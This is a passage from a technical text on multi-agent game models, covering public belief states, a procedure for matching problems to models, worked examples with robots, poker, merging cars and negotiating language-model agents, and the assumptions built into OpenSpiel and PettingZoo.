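For two players with opposed rewards and public actions, the counterpart of $\Pi_t$ is the public belief state. It consists of the public history and, for each player, a probability distribution over that player's private information. Both distributions follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule.

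In Kuhn poker, the public history alone does not determine the value of a position. If $\alpha = 0$ in the family of equilibria from the previous section, the first player always checks. After a check, an observer who knows the strategies still thinks the first player is equally likely to hold any of the three cards, and the hand is worth $-1/18$ to the first player. If $\alpha = 1/3$, the first player always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. After a check, the first player then holds the jack with probability 0.4 and the queen with probability 0.6, and the hand is worth $-0.6$. The public history is "check" in both cases, so a program that assigns a value to this position also needs the observer's beliefs about the cards as input.

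Once public belief states replace positions, the game has perfect information. In each turn, the player to move announces its action probabilities for every private hand it might hold, and all players update their beliefs. A program can then search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the resulting belief states, much as chess programs do with positions. ReBeL, which Noam Brown, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong introduced in 2020, combines this kind of search with a neural network that estimates the value of public belief states. The Bayesian action decoder, published a year earlier, uses the same construction for teams.

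Each action is again much larger than in the original game. In Texas hold'em, an action contains a separate set of probabilities for each of the 1,326 possible hands. If the player had three options with each hand and did not randomise, there would be more than $10^{632}$ possible actions. In Stratego, a player may have more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of pieces, so a single action would be too large for any computer to write down.

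Solving the game over public beliefs gives the right value for the original game, but the resulting strategy may not be safe there. Garrido-Merchán writes that an equilibrium of the new game induces an equilibrium of the original, but the two-round door game shows that this is not always true. A guard who tosses a coin in round two acts optimally given its belief, but in the original game it loses 2 to an intruder who takes the better door twice. In the new game, prescriptions are public, so the same deviation would reveal the secret at once and earn the intruder only 5/3. The coin toss is therefore part of an equilibrium of the new game but not of the original.

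Relatedly, Kovařík and colleagues note that the subgames they build at public belief states serve to compute values, not to recover strategies. To get a safe strategy for the rest of the game, a solver can also track how much the opponent may still earn in each private situation without regretting its earlier moves. In the door game, an intruder earns 1 in round one by starting with the better door and 1/2 by starting with the worse one, so keeping the total at 7/4 allows at most 3/4 and 5/4, respectively, in round two. The 5/8 found earlier is the only probability of watching the same door again that satisfies both limits.

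## Matching a model to a problem

Translating a problem from one model to another can make its description far longer or discard labels that a solver needs, so it is better to choose a suitable model from the start. Six questions usually identify that model. They all concern the conditions in which the agents will be deployed, because simulators often provide information that the deployed agents will lack.

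### An ordered procedure

The modeller first lists the players. An agent that follows a known, fixed rule is not a player, because its behaviour can go into the transition function. The questions then follow in this order:

1. What will each agent know when it acts? If one controller receives all the observations and issues all the actions, the problem is an MDP or a POMDP. If several agents decide and each sees everything that affects the future, it is a Markov game. If some agents lack relevant facts, it is a POSG or a tree.
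2. Does a compact state recur? If many different pasts lead to situations that are alike in every way that matters, states keep the description short. If almost every past leads to a new situation and there are few enough to list, a tree is simpler.
3. How do the rewards relate? Shared rewards turn a POSG into a Dec-POMDP, and opposed rewards give a two-player game a value. With mixed rewards there may be many equilibria that pay differently.
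4. Does a later mover see the earlier moves? If so, the game is turn-based. If not, the moves count as simultaneous, even if hours pass between them.
5. How long does play last? A finite tree needs a last round. Endless play needs states, and usually a discount factor or a chance of stopping.
6. What counts as a solution? The goal may be a guaranteed payoff, the best result for a team, an equilibrium, or a good reply to particular opponents. A modeller who wants a good reply has to return to the list of players, because those opponents now belong to the environment.

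Garrido-Merchán also asks about deployment, but to choose a training method. The five questions are how the rewards relate; what the agents observe; whether a central controller issues the actions; whether the other agents are fixed, trained together or unknown; and how many agents there are. None of them concerns the order of moves, the length of play or whether states recur. Someone who starts from a finished simulator has usually settled those three features already, sometimes without intending to.

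Garrido-Merchán also asks about the number of agents, which the six questions above don't cover. The number matters because when there are many interchangeable agents, each can respond to the distribution of the others instead of to individuals. The resulting policies form an approximate equilibrium of the real game, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ agents. This factor is 0.316 for ten agents and 0.01 for ten thousand, and it is multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. The approximation therefore suits city traffic much better than a warehouse with ten robots.

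### Warehouse robots with and without a network

Suppose a central scheduler observes the positions of ten warehouse robots and all open orders, and chooses each robot's next move. The robots share a reward, the positions and orders form a compact state, and only the scheduler makes decisions. The problem is therefore an MDP with joint actions, as Garrido-Merchán also concludes.

Modelling the task as a Dec-POMDP would prevent the robots from using what the scheduler knows, and would turn a problem in P (relative to the number of joint actions) into a NEXP-complete one. If each robot instead received a reward for its own deliveries, the problem would become a general-sum Markov game, and blocking another robot's aisle could be part of an equilibrium.

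With two robots in each of five aisles and five moves per robot, there are still almost ten million joint actions. But robots mostly get in each other's way within an aisle. If the value of a joint action is a sum of one term per aisle, the scheduler only has to compare 25 pairs of moves per aisle, or 125 in all.

Now suppose the network is unreliable. In Garrido-Merchán's version of this case, each robot sees only its own sensor readings at run time, so the model is a Dec-POMDP. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) defines Dec-POMDPs as problems whose agents cannot explicitly share information. A network that usually works allows more sharing than that, but a Dec-POMDP can still represent it by treating sending a message as an action and its arrival as an observation.

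In the example of the two robots whose private signals name the correct door with probability 0.8, suppose robot 1's announcement of its signal arrives 90 per cent of the time. A plan that assumes a perfect network has robot 2 wait for the announcement and follow it, with a predicted success probability of 0.80. The team's actual success probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, because robot 2 sometimes waits for an announcement that never arrives. A plan based on the Dec-POMDP also has robot 2 follow its own signal when it hears nothing, which raises the team's success probability to $0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.784$.

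Decentralised robots also depend on shared conventions, and a team's own score doesn't show whether its robots could work with others that learned different ones. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing this with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs have to work together. The sofa movers would fail if one run had settled on the left door and another on the right. This matters when someone replaces one robot or updates its software.

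### Two-player poker

In two-player poker, each player sees its own cards and all bets, the rewards are opposed, the players take turns, and a hand ends after a few moves. Different betting sequences lead to different beliefs about the cards, so positions within a hand rarely recur. A single hand is therefore best modelled as an extensive-form game with perfect recall. Between hands, the cards go back into the deck, and only the chip counts and the dealer's position matter. A match in which players can run out of chips is therefore a Markov game whose states are the chip counts and the dealer's position, with each hand played as an extensive-form game within a state.

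Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than $6 \times 10^{161}$ information states (Yang and Wang, 2020, *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*). Programs for such games therefore work from the rules instead of a stored game tree.

A Markov game whose state includes both hands would let each player see the opponent's card. Kuhn poker would then have value 0 instead of $-1/18$, and neither player would have a reason to bluff.

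Another simplification is to model the game from one player's view. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models through self-play, uses an MDP whose states describe, for example, the board or the cards in hand. For poker, this model is correct only if the state includes the betting and the opponent's strategy stays fixed, but that strategy changes while both players learn. Even against a fixed opponent, solving the MDP gives only a best response to that opponent.

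### Cars merging on a motorway

A driver wants to join a motorway while another car approaches in the lane they need. Yang and Wang use driving to explain why decision makers must anticipate each other, since human drivers predict what other cars will do and then give way or accelerate. Both drivers can see the cars' positions and speeds, which form a compact state, but neither can see whether the other is in a hurry or paying attention. Both want to avoid a crash, and each would like to go first. They act at the same time, and the encounter lasts a few seconds. The problem therefore fits a general-sum POSG with short time steps.

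Three simpler models fail here. With a shared reward, the merging car would count on the other driver to carry out the best joint plan. With opposed rewards, it would expect the other driver to seek a crash and might never merge. In a turn-based game where the merging car moves first, the other driver always sees the move and yields. But if the other driver has not seen the move and plays as in the randomised equilibrium of chicken, a third of the attempts to merge end in a crash.

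The last of the six questions changes the model again, to a POMDP in which the other driver's type is hidden. Human drivers do not follow an equilibrium that an engineer has computed, so a good reply to how they actually drive is more useful. Suppose, with the payoffs of chicken, that 60 per cent of drivers always yield and the rest never do. Yielding then has an expected payoff of $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 4.4$, and going has $0.6 \times 7 = 4.2$. If yielding drivers brake early 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent of the time, the car does best to go only if it sees the other driver brake early, which raises its expected payoff to 4.72.

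Choosing the payoffs takes as much care as choosing the model. Going is better than yielding if the other driver yields with probability above 2/3. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead of 0, this threshold rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Seeing the other driver brake early once raises the probability that they will yield only from 60 to 86 per cent, so under the new payoff the car should wait.

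### Language models with private instructions

Two language-model agents negotiate a price, and each has private instructions, such as the highest price it may pay. They take turns, see each other's messages and stop after a limited number of rounds. The negotiation is a general-sum POSG and is most conveniently modeled as a FOSG, with the transcript as public information and each agent's instructions and notes as private information.

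Suppose the seller's lowest acceptable price is 20 or 80 with equal probability, and the buyer, who values the item at 100, makes one final offer. If both know this price, the buyer offers it and gains 50 on average. If only the seller knows it, an offer of 20 succeeds half the time and gains 40 on average, while an offer of 80 always succeeds but gains only 20. The buyer therefore offers 20, and half the negotiations fail even though a price between 80 and 100 would have suited both sides.

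A Markov game in which both players see the seller's limit predicts a deal every time. So does a Dec-POMDP with a shared reward, because the seller would announce its limit. An evaluator who used either model would blame the agents for missed deals that result from sensible play under private information.

Most recent papers on language-model agents choose a model that fits the rewards and information in their setting. For cooperating agents, they use Dec-POMDPs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) does so because its settings are fully cooperative. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) gives the practical reason that a Dec-POMDP separates shared material, such as the task description and approved facts, from private notes that may be wrong. Designers then have to decide who may speak, to whom and how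 much, which reduces pointless exchanges.

Several papers use POSGs when agents have private information and their rewards may differ. *SOM* (2026) calls the POSG a standard framework for sequential decisions by several agents. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) defines a closely related model in which every observation is a string of text, to make the interface between the language model and its environment explicit. *EpiAgent* (2026), which covers both bargaining and Kuhn poker, splits the state into a changing part and private information that stays fixed. In its model, agents can take only a null action when it is not their turn, and each agent keeps a belief about the others' private information but not about their beliefs. *DICE* (2026) separates a public stream from private histories, much as a FOSG does, but calls its model an incomplete-information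 Markov game.

Papers on bargaining tend to start from economic models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adapts a model of alternating offers and compares agents with the model's prediction that rational negotiators agree within two rounds. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an extensive-form game with incomplete information, in which the rules and the counterpart are separate from the agent's policy. Because the counterpart follows a fixed program, differences in results come from the agents.

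Because the counterpart is fixed, the tested agent also faces a POMDP, whose best policy the evaluators can compute. In one test the agent receives the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden limits and attitude, and in another it receives the hidden facts themselves. Comparing its results with and without this help shows whether it infers badly or acts badly on what it knows. Among 13 language-model agents, the leading ones closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how good a price they got. The agents played against only one set of simulated negotiators, so the results do not show how they would fare against opponents who adapt.

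Papers that train models on competitive games, such as *Stratagem* (2026) and *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), often use Markov games. In *Strat-Reasoner*, each new state is the old text plus the latest public response, while the agent's reasoning stays hidden. This state is enough for chess, where the moves determine the position. In a negotiation, the transcript is not a Markov state, because a seller who will accept no less than 20 and one who will accept no less than 80 may write the same message and then react differently to the next offer.

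Language models may also fail to satisfy the general theory's assumptions of perfect recall and a known set of strategies. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes the context window, the amount of text an agent can take in at once, in the definition of its Dec-POMDP. An agent whose negotiation outgrows this window has imperfect recall, unless it keeps adequate notes. Garrido-Merchán adds that nobody has characterised the set of possible strategies, and suggests testing a limited number of prompts against each other and analysing the resulting payoff table.

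### Models that are too simple or too general

An overly simple model often gives agents information that they will not have. In the door game where both players know the better door, the guard's optimal plan is to watch it two thirds of the time. A guard who doesn't know which door is better cannot carry out this plan, and loses at least 1 on average, instead of the predicted 2/3, to an intruder who does know and plays well. Solving the simpler model does not reveal the error, because the solution is correct for the game it describes.

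An overly general model can be accurate but leave out structure that would make the problem easier to solve. The repeated door game is also a POSG in which every observation reveals the state and the last joint action. A general POSG solver bases actions on histories. After 20 successful entries, there are $2^{20}$ possible histories, more than a million, and the guard should watch the left door with probability 0.628 after every one of them. Similarly, a solver for arbitrary rewards cannot rely on the minimax theorem, even when the rewards are opposed.

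A model that is too general wastes computing time, which people usually notice, while one that is too simple can produce a wrong answer that looks reliable. In a team or a two-player zero-sum game, the simple model still gives a useful bound, because extra information cannot hurt the side that receives it as long as any opponent's information stays the same. For example, the two robots cannot do better than the 0.80 they would achieve with a perfect network, so if they reach 0.784 with an unreliable one, they can gain at most 0.016 more.

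This bound does not hold when rewards are mixed, because information can then hurt the player who receives it. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver is worse off for seeing the other commit to going straight.

### Training with more information than deployment allows

Designers often use the full state of a simulator to train agents that will later act only on their own observations. This is safe if the extra information is used only in training. In a common version of centralised training with decentralised execution, each agent has an actor that chooses actions from that agent's observations, while a critic uses the full state to estimate how good those actions are. The designers discard the critic after training.

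Suppose robot 2 follows its signal. When robot 1 enters the correct door, it receives 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. A critic that is given the correct door can replace this noisy reward with its average, 0.8, which makes learning steadier. After robot 1 receives the signal "left", going left is worth $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ on average and going right $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. These values are the same as without a critic, so the best action does not change.

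Copying a better-informed teacher is riskier. A teacher that sees the correct door always enters it, and robots that imitate it as closely as they can will each follow their own signal. If those signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, the team succeeds 36 per cent of the time, while two robots that always go left succeed 50 per cent of the time. In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see the tiger never needs to listen for it, so its pupils never learn to listen.

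Garrido-Merchán notes that centralised critics also do not guarantee which equilibrium the agents reach, so two robots that always go left may keep doing so.

Another option is value factorisation, in which each agent learns a score for each of its own actions and the estimated joint value increases with every agent's score. The agents can then maximise this estimate without communicating if each picks its highest-scoring action. This form cannot represent every team problem. Suppose the sofa movers get 1.1 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 0 otherwise. Mover 1 would need a higher score for left when mover 2 goes left and a higher score for right when mover 2 goes right, but its scores cannot depend on mover 2's action.

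### What OpenSpiel and PettingZoo assume

Software libraries have a built-in model. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) represents games as extensive-form games that the program generates move by move. Most of its games give rewards only at the end and use no discounting. To encode the repeated door game with $\gamma = 1/2$ without discounting, a programmer can add a chance move that ends play with probability 1/2 after each round.

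OpenSpiel also allows nodes where all players move at once. Any such game can be serialised, so that players move in turn without seeing each other's current moves. Lanctot and colleagues still treat simultaneous-move games separately, partly because Bellman-style methods can sometimes solve them but do not work for hidden information in general. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) reports that the library's learning algorithms need the serialised form, and uses OpenSpiel's built-in converter. Converting a Markov game too early may therefore hide the structure that makes it easier to solve.

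The library also distinguishes an information state, which keeps everything relevant that a player has seen and done, from an observation, which may contain less. A programmer who gives a table-based algorithm observations instead of information states may create a player with imperfect recall, in which case the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold. In the football paper's implementation, the information state has two entries for the first player's secret type, and the second player's copy has zeros there because the real values would reveal the type.

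PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, the library's interface for simultaneous moves, follows the POSG model, but its `state()` function also returns a global view for centralised training. Only a critic or similar training component should receive that view. An actor that receives it may train well and then fail in deployment, where `state()` does not exist.

The single reward per round can also hide mistakes about the order of events. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which eight pursuers try to surround evaders. The pursuers moved, the evaders moved at random, and then the program checked for captures, so luck affected the pursuers' rewards. Swapping two lines of code removed this effect, and the pursuers then learned to collect about 22 per cent more reward with one learning algorithm and 16 per cent more with another.
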